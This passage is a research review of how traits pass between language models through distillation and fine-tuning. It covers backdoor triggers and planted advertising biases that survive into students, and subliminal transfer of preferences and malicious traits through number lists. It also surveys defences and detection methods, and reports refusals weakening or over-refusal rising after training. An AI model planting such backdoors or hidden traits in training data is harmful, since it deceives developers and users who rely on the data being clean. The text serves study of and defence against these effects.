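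The study used one rare string, one English sentence of refusal and models with at most about 4 billion weights. Instruction-tuned models already refuse readily, so some responses to control strings may be general over-caution. The Qwen students were the smallest, and the model families differ in their pretraining, so the experiment cannot show why only Qwen needed the teacher. Poisoned prompts made up 5 percent of the transfer set, a proportion the researchers describe as a stress test. With 2 percent, or 60 prompts, the Qwen student's final selectivity for the trigger was only 0.008.

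### When the transfer data contains no trigger

Rare triggers generally do not pass to a student whose transfer data lacks them. When Sumit and colleagues left out all the triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero for every family and trigger position. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), standard backdoors worked about 20 percent of the time in the teachers but less than 6 percent in students distilled on clean data. However, attackers can design backdoors to survive distillation.

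A bias that needs no trigger is harder to keep out of the student, because it appears in the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. It can even become more frequent in the student than in the teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted biases such as product advertisements in teachers. When the bias was aimed at a single task, the share of biased answers rose from 69.4 percent in the teacher to 76.9 percent in the student.

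In a version aimed at many tasks, the student gave biased answers about 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks not used in the distillation. Where the ratio was 29, the teacher's rate must have been below 4 percent, so a check of the teacher on that task could easily have missed the bias.

### Distillation as a backdoor remedy

Since ordinary triggers rarely survive distillation on clean data, a developer who suspects a backdoor could distil the model into a student with different weights. This requires a transfer set without the trigger and a clean base model. It can also reduce accuracy when the student is smaller than the teacher. On a test of general knowledge, Sumit and colleagues' teachers averaged 55 to 64 percent and their students 37 to 46 percent.

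Most published defences instead use distillation to repair the infected network, so the student starts from the backdoored weights. In Neural Attention Distillation, by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small set of clean pictures. The copy becomes the teacher and the original becomes the student. At several layers, the method squares the activations and sums them across all channels to map where in the picture the features are strongest. The student trains to classify the clean pictures correctly and to match the teacher's maps, so that the trigger's location no longer stands out.

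With 5 percent of the clean training data, this lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 99 to 7 percent, while fine-tuning alone lowered it to 37 percent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 83.5 to 80.8 percent, about the same as with fine-tuning. The remaining success rate varied by attack, with 2.5 percent for one and 20 percent for another.

Later researchers found Neural Attention Distillation less reliable. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that backdoor attacks still succeeded at a noticeable rate after its use, and improved on it by also matching the relations between attention maps. For pretrained language models, *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) found that Neural Attention Distillation and plain distillation were both weak defences, even with 256 clean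 examples per class.

Newer defences for text do better, partly because they use information about the trigger. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BeDKD* that ordinary distillation from a poisoned teacher can teach the student the backdoor along with the correct behaviour. Their method first identifies some of the poisoned training examples, then alternates between training the student to match the teacher on clean examples and training it to differ from the teacher on poisoned ones. They compared it with W2SDefense, an earlier method that distils from a separate teacher trained on clean data. The table gives attack success rates averaged over six attacks.

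| Text classification task | No defence | Fine-tuning | W2SDefense | BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96% | 67% | 27% | 2% |
| Offensive language | 98% | 84% | 18% | 1% |
| News topics | 99% | 60% | 3% | 1% |

BeDKD requires the poisoned training set, which someone who has only downloaded a finished model usually lacks. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need it, for language models that fill in many blanked-out tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The method finds the trigger by looking for a token that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the rest of the prompt. A frozen copy of the compromised model then acts as the teacher on 512 clean prompts, where it behaves normally. Across four models and two kinds of attack, the attacks' average success rate fell from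 95 to 1 percent.

A backdoor may survive such a repair even if the attack's success rate is low afterwards. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that repaired models can retain features of the backdoor, which attackers may be able to reactivate. This is a particular concern when other developers fine-tune the repaired model for their own tasks.

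## Can a student pick up traits from data that never mention them?

In the previous section, the student picked up planted advertisements from the teacher's answers, where a careful reader could have found them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can also pick up a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

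### A preference for cats, passed on in numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation, in which they tell it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and use the rest to fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the original model that never sees the cat prompt. They then ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

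In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 2.0 percent of its answers before such training and 67.7 percent afterwards. The 67.7 percent figure is an average of six runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 86 percent.

The effect also occurs when the teacher writes program code or paraphrases existing text. A teacher can also pass on a preference trained into its weights, which is a less artificial way to give it a trait than a system prompt. Students of such a teacher named cats 19.2 percent of the time after nine passes through the data.

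Students can pick up harmful traits the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher to be malicious but had it write only number sequences. After ordinary fine-tuning on those sequences, 29.55 percent of the student's responses were malicious.

### Why a content filter misses the signal

Suppose a neutral model would continue a certain list with 4 or 7, each with 50 percent probability, and the cat prompt changes this to 60 percent for 4 and 40 percent for 7. Neither number is related to cats, and both are common in ordinary lists, so a filter that checks one example at a time has no basis for removing either.

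The signal lies in the frequencies. Liu and colleagues measure it with a preference gap, which for a response r is

G(r) = log P(r | trait prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompts)

In the example, G is 0.18 for a 4 and −0.22 for a 7. The teacher writes 4 more often, so the average gap in its output is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.02. This average is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the probabilities. A thousand independent choices like this would add up to about 20, or odds of several hundred million to one that the numbers came from the cat-loving teacher. But only someone who thinks of trying a cat prompt and can compute both sets of probabilities can calculate those odds.

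Screening the data more strictly doesn't solve the problem. Blank and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screen for numbers with any conceivable link to cats, such as 9 for their nine lives or the character codes that spell "cat". Students still acquired the preference for cats from the numbers that passed.

The small signals build up during training. Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.05 to 0.27) between an example's preference gap and how far one training step on that example moved the student towards the trait. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of this increase comes from the grouping, since averages are less noisy than single examples.

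### Coupled tokens and diverging teachers

Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation in 2025, which was that some tokens are coupled. A language model computes every token's logit from the same list of internal numbers, which is much shorter than its vocabulary, so it cannot adjust every logit independently. Suppose the logit of "owl" equals the first internal number, a, and the logit of "087" is 0.8a + 0.6b, where b is the second. Raising a by 1 to make "owl" more likely also adds 0.8 to the logit of "087". A teacher that favours owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would come to favour owls.

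Some evidence supports the idea that traits transfer through tokens coupled to them. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that just putting "087" in a model's prompt can make it favour owls. But Schrodi and colleagues later found that the preference still transferred when they trained students only on tokens without such a coupling.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. At most positions in a list of numbers, a teacher that prefers cats and one that prefers owls would write the same digit, so the digit can't be used to tell them apart. When the researchers excluded the divergence tokens from the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. This shows where the signal is, but not how a few unusual digits make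 a student prefer cats.

### A steering vector that the student learns

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it talk like a pirate. Blank and colleagues argue that the cat prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one.

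Let h be the original model's activations, h_student the trained student's, and x a request to continue a list of numbers. The two vectors are averages over many such requests:

v_teacher = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The vector v_teacher is the shift that the cat prompt causes, and the student's shift is the one that training causes. The student's shift became steadily more aligned with v_teacher during training. Students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers showed little alignment, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

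The researchers then tested whether each vector was enough to produce the effect (sufficiency) and whether the effect depended on it (necessity).

| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector, sufficiency | Add v_teacher, with no cat prompt, while the teacher writes numbers | Students acquire the preference |
| Teacher vector, necessity | Keep the cat prompt but remove v_teacher while the teacher writes | Nearly all of the effect disappears |
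| Student vector, sufficiency | Add v_student to the original model, without training | The model favours the animal much more often |
| Student vector, necessity | Reset the trained student along v_student | More than half of the effect disappears |

The last test resets the student's activations along only one direction, v_student. Suppose v_student points along the first of two activations, and on some question the original model's activations would be (2, 4) and the student's are (3.4, 5). The reset gives (2, 5), which undoes the student's change along v_student and keeps everything else it learned. Some of the preference survives the reset, so a single vector does not explain the whole effect.

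The vector also helps explain how training on numbers can give a student a preference. Adding v_teacher to the original model at one position in the prompt made the teacher's number lists more predictable, lowering the loss per token from 0.727 to 0.682. This was about a third of the improvement from giving the model the cat prompt itself. A student can therefore reduce its training loss by learning this shift, which also makes it favour cats when asked about animals. Students even learned random vectors that the researchers had added to a teacher, although these had no recognisable effect on what the students wrote about.

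If this account is right, a preference should transfer only when its vector can change the model's answers. Blank and colleagues tested this for 16 animals by adding each v_teacher to the untrained model and, separately, training a student on that teacher's numbers. The two results correlated at 0.752 in Qwen2.5-7B. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made the model answer with the animal, and none of these preferences transferred. The peacock vector was strong, but the preference had not transferred after two passes through the data, although it had after ten.

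### Why a different base model helps

Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning worked mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Blank and colleagues tested this by training other models on number lists generated by the Qwen2.5-7B teacher whose outputs favoured cats.

| Student | Names cats before training | Names cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (same as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
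| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Traits did not transfer between Qwen models of different sizes, because these models come from separate pretraining runs. The proposed explanation is that a steering vector changes what a model writes about cats and also changes unrelated output, such as digits, in ways that depend on that model's weights. Filtering removes the text about cats but leaves the changes in the digits. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the odd digits by learning the vector. In another model, the direction that represents cats has different side effects, so learning it would not help to predict the digits.

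A further test supports this. Qwen's vectors made Qwen's own number lists more predictable, whereas OLMo's vectors for the same traits made them less predictable. Two versions of OLMo-3-7B had the same origin, but one was trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. Each version's vectors made the other's lists more predictable. A developer who wants a different base model should therefore choose one from a different pretraining run, not just a different fine-tuned version.

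### How much depends on the training method

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students acquired the preference under LoRA, but not under full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tried. Nief and colleagues independently found the same and showed that transfer depends on the rank of the LoRA addition. A Qwen student named wolves 8.9 percent of the time before training. Training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves raised this to 21 percent at rank 8 and 50 percent at rank 32, but only 22 percent at rank 256. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

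Transfer also depended on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, Blank and colleagues' students fitted the numbers about as well as with Adam but did not acquire the preference. A few of LoRA's weights had very large gradients that obscured the weak, consistent signal along v_teacher. Adam prevents this by rescaling each weight's update. Other researchers have reported transfer with carefully tuned plain gradient descent, though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it.

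The preference can also depend on the wording around the question. The wolf student that reached 50 percent had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". When Nief and colleagues left that prompt out of the test, the student named wolves only 13 percent of the time. Switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, so the preference was apparently tied to words that appeared in every training example.

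Nief and colleagues may go too far in concluding that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent results with OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method is not public. They also found a similar effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, under full training with plain gradient descent. When Blank and colleagues steered a teacher strongly towards a style instead of prompting it, students trained on the numbers it generated took on some of the style even under full fine-tuning.

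Data may carry a trait even when a student trained on them fails to acquire it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained two Llama 3 models on their own number lists, and the models' preferences hardly changed. The same data did produce the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers.

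### What this means for ordinary distillation

Most distillation uses a large model to train a smaller one, so the two cannot have the same starting weights. DeepSeek's students, for example, started from Llama and Qwen models. The number experiments suggest that such students are unlikely to pick up traits this way. The risk is greater when a developer uses one fine-tuned version of a model to write training data for another version of the same model.

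*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) examines a realistic case of this second kind. Teacher models with a favourite animal generated reasoning for school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. Training students on the rest raised the probability of naming the animal by 13.3 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B, but by only about 0.3 to 1.1 points in the other four models.

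A different base model offers less protection when a student learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, a public model with open training data, by objecting to its correct answers to factual questions. The model gave in 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). In half the pairs used for DPO, the better answer came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

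Only 11 examples in the data, or 0.004 percent, involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers gave in to the user. Yet swapping the labels, so that the smaller Qwen model's answers counted as better, produced a model that gave in only 0.6 percent of the time. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76 percent of the variation in the student's rate.

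DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, including differences nobody intended. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers alone produced less than half the increase. Removing up to 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible had little effect, probably because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset. These answers are ordinary prose on many subjects, unlike lists of numbers, and may contain cues that different models respond to in similar ways.

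Data deliberately selected to promote a trait can also affect models other than the one used to select it. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select the 25,000 answer pairs, out of 740,000, that best matched a prompt for flattering the user or for wanting to harm people. The pairs looked unrelated to either trait. Training on them with DPO strengthened the intended trait in all five students, four of which were different models from the one used for selection.

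### Related traits can transfer instead

A test for the teacher's exact trait may miss what the student has learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities to love, then measured how training on their output changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. For a teacher with trait z and an answer z′, the gain is

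SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [p_student(z′ | q) / p_base(z′ | q)]

Training a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's log-probability gain over a control student was 0.16 for vermilion, 6.21 for scarlet and 10.89 for red. A gain of 0.16 multiplies a probability by about 1.2, and a gain of 6.21 multiplies it by about 500. All the reddish colours rose together for the first 50 training steps, and then red and scarlet gained more than the others.

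In 678 of 900 cases, or 75.3 percent, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 56.4 percent of cases, at least one of those traits came from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of red. The teacher's trait still had the largest gain in about a quarter of cases, compared with one in thirty by chance, so the transfer is far from random.

Zhao and Zhong also compared the proposed explanations. Adding the teacher's prompt vector to the untrained model predicted the whole pattern of gains better than any measure based on coupled tokens. Its correlations in twelve settings ranged from 0.35 to 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for the coupled-token measures. These are only correlations, and every student had the same base model as its teacher.

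Sometimes a student picks up the topic of a teacher's preference but not whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model. The teacher's attitude made more difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 percent of answers when the teacher loved it and 3 percent when the teacher hated it.

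An acquired trait can also affect generated pictures. When Amjith and colleagues used a student with a cat trait to process the prompts for an image generator, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Students with a colour trait changed the pictures by less than one percentage point.

### Putting the hidden trait into words

The teacher's prompt shaped the data, so one way to find the trait is to search for a prompt that explains the data. Hu and colleagues show that, with enough data, no prompt predicts the teacher's responses better than the one it had. This is because the expected loss is again the teacher's entropy plus a KL divergence, and the divergence is zero only for the true prompt.

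It is impossible to try every prompt, so a method called SALVE approximates the search. It first trains a "soft prompt", a block of numbers that replaces the words of the system prompt, to make the data as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns those numbers into sentences. The first attempt is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

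SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method that also turns a soft prompt into words, did so in 7, and none of the seven other methods ever did. SALVE also identified the animal from data that had failed to change the student, including the Llama 3 lists. When Hu and colleagues diluted the biased numbers with neutral ones, SALVE identified the animal whenever the mixture still affected a student.

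The search requires access to the model's weights, training the soft prompt, and scoring up to 768 candidate texts on 256 examples each. It was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. Some recovered prompts also contain made-up details. One, recovered from data chosen to encourage flattery, included a remark about being judgmental about carbs. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that researchers had built to contain a hidden trait, so the search's success rate on ordinary training data is unknown.

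A developer who already has the student can examine its weights instead. Amjith and colleagues converted the weight changes made by LoRA into the words they make more likely, which identified nearly every student's trait without the training data.

### Limiting the transfer during training

Yanagisawa and colleagues' method, liminal training, does not require anyone to know the trait. It adds a penalty that keeps the student's token probabilities close to the original model's:

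loss = CE + λ × KL

CE is the cross-entropy on the training text, and KL here compares the student with the original model instead of the teacher. The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to 0. Applying the penalty only in the last pass worked worse, apparently because the student had already started to pick up the trait by then.

| Average change over five models | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
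|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the animal, after number lists | +3.0 points | +0.2 points |
| Probability of naming the animal, after mathematical reasoning | +3.32 points | +0.85 points |
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | +23.0 points | +22.2 points |

Although the average loss of accuracy was small, Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less than with ordinary fine-tuning. In Gemma-3-4B, the model most prone to the effect, the probability of naming the animal still rose by 4.1 points. The method also requires running the original model on the same text at each training step. Rewording the training prompts and freezing the early layers both worked less consistently. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misaligned behaviour, so they have no evidence on whether the method would stop it.

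Liu and colleagues did test a harmful trait. Their method tracks how far the student moves along that trait's direction and adds a penalty only when the movement leaves a permitted range. It reduced malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But the developer must know which trait to look for, because the method finds the direction by comparing prompts that express the trait with neutral ones. SALVE might supply a description of the trait, but neither study tested the two methods together.

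## Does safety training carry over when a model is fine-tuned or distilled?

Developers who adapt an assistant usually want it to keep refusing harmful requests, though they would be glad to lose most of the other inherited behaviour described so far. Adaptation often weakens refusals even when nobody intends it.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who reported the ten-example attack mentioned earlier, also tested harmless data in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, 31.8 percent of the replies received the worst score. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the data lowered this to about 20 to 22 percent, but the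 model was still less safe than before fine-tuning. High learning rates and small batches generally increased the damage.

Later work confirmed the effect and showed how much it varies. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models one pass of LoRA training on harmless data and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows the change in percentage points.

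| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but the size of the drop did not depend on the training data alone. Training on code had almost no effect on refusals in Qwen but nearly eliminated them in the smaller Llama. Even training on maths is not reliably harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B, became substantially less safe after LoRA training on school maths problems.

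Results also depend on the test. After medical training, the same Llama-3.1-8B model refused 79.5 percent of the requests in one set and 22.1 percent in another. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent, but the share of its answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67 to 96 percent.

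Published models show a less consistent pattern. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared the safety of 14 medical models with that of their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant difference overall, though seven of the 14 were safer. Some developers may have added their own safety training, which would hide any earlier loss.

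### An audit of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers often make one by training an existing language model further. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) examined how this training affects behaviour other than reasoning. They studied supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They compared the results with instruction-tuned models of the same sizes on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy, and handling of questions about events after the models' training.

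| Average over models | Instruction-tuned | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompts | 17.72% | 41.93% | 31.37% | 20.28% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompts | 4.91% | 4.46% | 14.40% | 10.50% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.52% | 82.73% | 15.77% | 32.00% |
| Refusals of questions about later events | 24.52% | 77.39% | 16.66% | 8.15% |

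A higher figure is better in the last row because the models cannot know the answers. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student may keep its teacher's style of answering but not its ability to judge when to decline. The distilled models' low rate of 8.15 percent fits that warning, although the audit did not test the teacher.

On harmful requests, the safety score fell from 80 percent in the instruction-tuned models to 20 percent in the distilled ones, but the distilled models did better on privacy. The privacy test puts personal details such as email addresses in the prompt, and the model should not repeat them. After three examples that encouraged disclosure, the instruction-tuned models leaked the details 96.53 percent of the time and the distilled models 49.70 percent.

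Some of the refusals may reflect a failure to answer "wrong" or "not wrong", as the prompt required, rather than caution. The smallest model from the supervised route refused every harmless ethics question when the prompt included no examples, but none when it included five.

Results also varied widely between models. Stereotyping rose from 16 to 39 percent in the smallest of the four distilled students, which has 1.5 billion weights, and by at most one percentage point in the others. Toxicity rose by over 11 points in two students and fell by 5 and 17 points in the other two. The toxicity baseline of 17.72 percent includes a fifth model that has no distilled counterpart. Without that model, the baseline is 20.01 percent, almost the same as the students' average of 20.28 percent.

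The rise in stereotyping under reinforcement learning also comes from one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which gave stereotyped answers to 43 percent of neutral prompts. The other two models scored below 1 percent. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepScaleR's developers built it from the same 1.5-billion-weight distilled student that scored 39 percent. DeepScaleR and that student also have nearly identical toxicity scores (23.6 and 23.3 percent). DeepScaleR therefore probably inherited most of this behaviour from the student, and the averages for two of the three routes largely reflect these two related models.

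These results do not show that the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, passed on the stereotypes. Even comparing a student with its starting point would show only that something changed during training, and the audit's baselines are not the students' starting points. *DeepSeek-R1* lists Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the base model of the smallest student, but the audit compares that student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The stereotypes could come from the mathematical base model, from the teacher's text, or from the lack of the instruction training that the baseline received. Likewise, the Llama student started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, not the instruction-tuned version, so it may rarely have refused requests even before distillation.

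### Distilling a student that already refuses

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small instruction-tuned students that already refused most harmful requests and distilled a larger model from the same company into each, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the larger model's probabilities. As a control, they also fine-tuned each student on the reference answers alone.

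They also varied the prompt template. A chat template adds special markers where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end, while a plain template leaves them out. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests from two test sets when prompted with the chat template.

| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat | Distilled, chat | Distilled, plain |
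|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Distillation in the chat format weakened refusals every time. But for Qwen on both tests and Gemma on SORRY-Bench, fine-tuning without a teacher weakened them slightly more, so the harmless examples alone were enough to cause the loss. The clearest sign that the teacher contributed is Llama's HarmBench result, where distillation added 17 points to the effect of fine-tuning.

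Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's template, but their figures suggest that the combination of student and teacher templates matters more. Compliance on SORRY-Bench was 51.4 percent when prompts for both Gemma, the student, and the teacher used the chat template, 18.3 percent when only Gemma's did, and 16.9 percent when only the teacher's did.

Training in the plain format is not a complete safeguard either. When tested in the plain format, the Gemma student distilled in that format complied with 34.8 percent of HarmBench requests, compared with 27.6 percent for the student distilled in the chat format and 17.8 percent for the original model. Some of the loss of safety had apparently shifted to the format used in training. Anyone who relies on this method therefore has to control the format in which users' prompts reach the model.

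### Training on a safe teacher's answers

A developer could instead distil the refusals themselves. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on its replies. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent of prompts, but the students gave more unsafe answers than they had before training. Their rates rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent in Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7 to 8.3 percent in Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5 to 13.9 percent in Llama-3-8B, though the rise in Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant.

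The researchers partly blame "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject at some length, such as the history of a war. Another model counted 33 percent of the teacher's replies as boundary answers. A student may learn from them to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher would stop. Removing them reduced the damage and made two of the students safer than before. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that students magnify the teacher's own rare failures. They mainly blame catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases earlier learning, here the students' original safety training. Removing the boundary answers tested neither of these last two explanations.

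*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with SafeChain, an existing dataset of safe answers and reasoning from a larger teacher model. Training on it raised the rate of harmful answers on the StrongReject test from 36 to 58 percent in Qwen3-1.7B and from 8 to 41 percent in Qwen3-4B. The rate fell in both models on another test, WildJailbreak, so whether the training appeared to help or harm safety depended on the test used.

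Distillation can nevertheless pass on refusals selectively. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher so strongly towards refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students learned its safety behaviour without the excessive refusal. SafeSteer scores text that the student writes, which may partly explain why its results differ from those of training on a fixed set of teacher answers.

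A more elaborate approach, deliberative alignment, teaches the student to reason about safety rules. A teacher receives the rules with each prompt and writes its reasoning and a reply. The developer filters out unsafe replies, deletes the rules from the prompts, and trains the student on the remaining prompts, reasoning and replies. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried this with seven teachers and six students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. Safer teachers did not consistently produce safer students, and all the students retained some unsafe behaviour even after learning to reason about safety.

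The unsafe behaviour was often unstable. For many of the harmful prompts that a student answered unsafely, it answered safely in more than half of eight further attempts. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's token probabilities and internal activations with those of its base model. The two models were more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers came from behaviour the base model already had. But this is a correlation, and any answer in which the student reverted to an older way of writing would also make the two models look more alike.

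### Why refusals are easier to lose than many flaws

Clean fine-tuning probably disturbs refusals more easily than backdoors, because harmful requests closely resemble the ordinary inputs it uses, while a backdoor's trigger does not. Harmful and harmless requests both ask for something, often in the same words and chat format. Each harmless example trains the model to do as the user asks, so its gradient can conflict with the one that maintains refusals. This would also explain why Seth and colleagues found that fine-tuning on general instructions does more damage than fine-tuning on maths.

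*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) found a conflict of this kind between medical training and both truthfulness and avoiding social bias. Most training examples that improved medical answers also pushed the model in directions that affected those two behaviours.

Another explanation, which applies when the student depends on the teacher to learn safe behaviour, is that harmless transfer data contains little evidence of what the teacher would refuse to do. A worked maths solution contains the steps for solving the problem, but no sign that the teacher would refuse to help make a weapon.

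Even when the training data covers sensitive subjects, the student may learn the teacher's conclusions more readily than its care in stating them. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge when a question calls for recognising differences between groups of people. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a religious education director, the original model wrongly said no but gave a harmless reason. The distilled model correctly said yes but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Some of the teacher's explanations also included harmful additions, so the student may have partly copied this behaviour. A lack of safety examples cannot explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because their transfer data consisted of safe replies to harmful prompts.

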